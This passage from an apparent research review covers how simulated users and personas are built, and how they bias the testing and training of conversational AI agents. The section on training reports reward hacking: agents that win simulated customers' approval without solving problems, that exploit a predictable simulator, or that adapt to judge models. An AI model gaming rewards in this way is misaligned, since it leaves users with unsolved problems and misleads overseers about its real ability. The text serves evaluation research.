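A large number of personas doesn't guarantee a realistic mix. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 profiles from 177 countries, and 99.8% of the candidates passed its screen for stereotypes. Yet the set is younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population. It also divides the personas almost equally among four attitudes to AI, from enthusiastic to sceptical. Equal groups are useful for testing whether an agent fails with sceptics, but an average across all the personas would reflect the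 mix the researchers chose rather than a real population.

Screening individual profiles can't catch every stereotype, because many appear only across a whole set. A profile of an older customer who is confused by tablets is fine on its own, but if every older customer in the test is confused by them, the developer may conclude that the agent fails with older people when it actually fails with customers who are confused by tablets.

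Simulated customers may also exaggerate the traits they are given. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that handwritten instructions produce exaggerated behaviour, by an amount that depends on the model. In simulations of psychology experiments, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found more extreme effects than in people, which it attributes to models acting out what they predict a participant would do. Exaggeration can be useful up to a point in a robustness test, just as engineers test bridges with more than their normal load. But an agent that learns to handle a caricature of an impatient customer might treat mildly impatient customers badly.

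Even a persona based on a real conversation can be misleading. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes profiles that record a user's annoyance with one agent as a permanent trait. The simulated user then distrusts every new agent and keeps asking for corrections to good work. A shop that built personas from complaints about its old assistant could therefore underestimate the new one.

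### Training agents against simulated users

A flawed simulator can do more than make an agent's test scores misleading, because an agent trained with it can learn to exploit the flaws. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if simulated customers approve poor work, the agent can earn rewards by winning approval without solving the problem. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) set different goals for training and evaluation. A simulator for training should behave as much like real users as possible, while one for evaluation should accurately predict how an agent will perform with real users. They found that improving a simulator for one purpose didn't necessarily improve it for the other.

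Variety helps even if it comes only from random sampling. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with the same simulated user at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. With the nearly deterministic user, the agent kept earning high rewards in training while its real ability at the task declined. With the more random user, its ability did not decline, probably because the agent couldn't rely on particular phrases.

Realism seems to help more than variety. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. This rose to 58.1% when the simulated user had been fine-tuned on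 real users' messages.

The role-playing user in that comparison had no persona. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with it beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting the conversations with real users' messages raised this to 59.9%, and random personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4% of the time. In a direct comparison, the assistants trained with real opening messages and with personas were about equally good, so there is little sign that the personas helped. The benchmark comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuning data, which may favour the fine-tuned user, but the study with people doesn't have that problem.

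Training with varied simulated customers may also help customer service agents deal with real people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trained one agent on conversations with the original simulator and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the evolved personas. In the live chats described earlier, the second agent's success rate was about 7 percentage points higher; the paper's headline figure of 23% is the relative gain. If the 239 chats are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Participants also saw optional suggestion cards, which generally offered one cooperative reply and one that questioned the agent, withheld information or pushed back. The cards may have made people behave more like the difficult customers in the training data.

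Other work is more encouraging. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users, helped a mid-sized open model outperform commercial ones, and that tests with people confirmed the result. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 behaviours found in them, such as gradually changing what counts as a good answer. In tests with nine other simulated users, agents trained with this simulator did better in every case than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

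Suh and colleagues recommend testing a trained agent with unfamiliar simulators, as a practical substitute for testing with people, to see whether it has learned one simulator's habits. The test correctly favoured the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. But the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user also beat the untrained one by at least 11.9 points out of 100 with all five simulators, including two fine-tuned on real messages, yet people saw no improvement. The same two language models scored the conversations in training and in this test, so the assistant may have adapted to those judges as well as to the simulated user.
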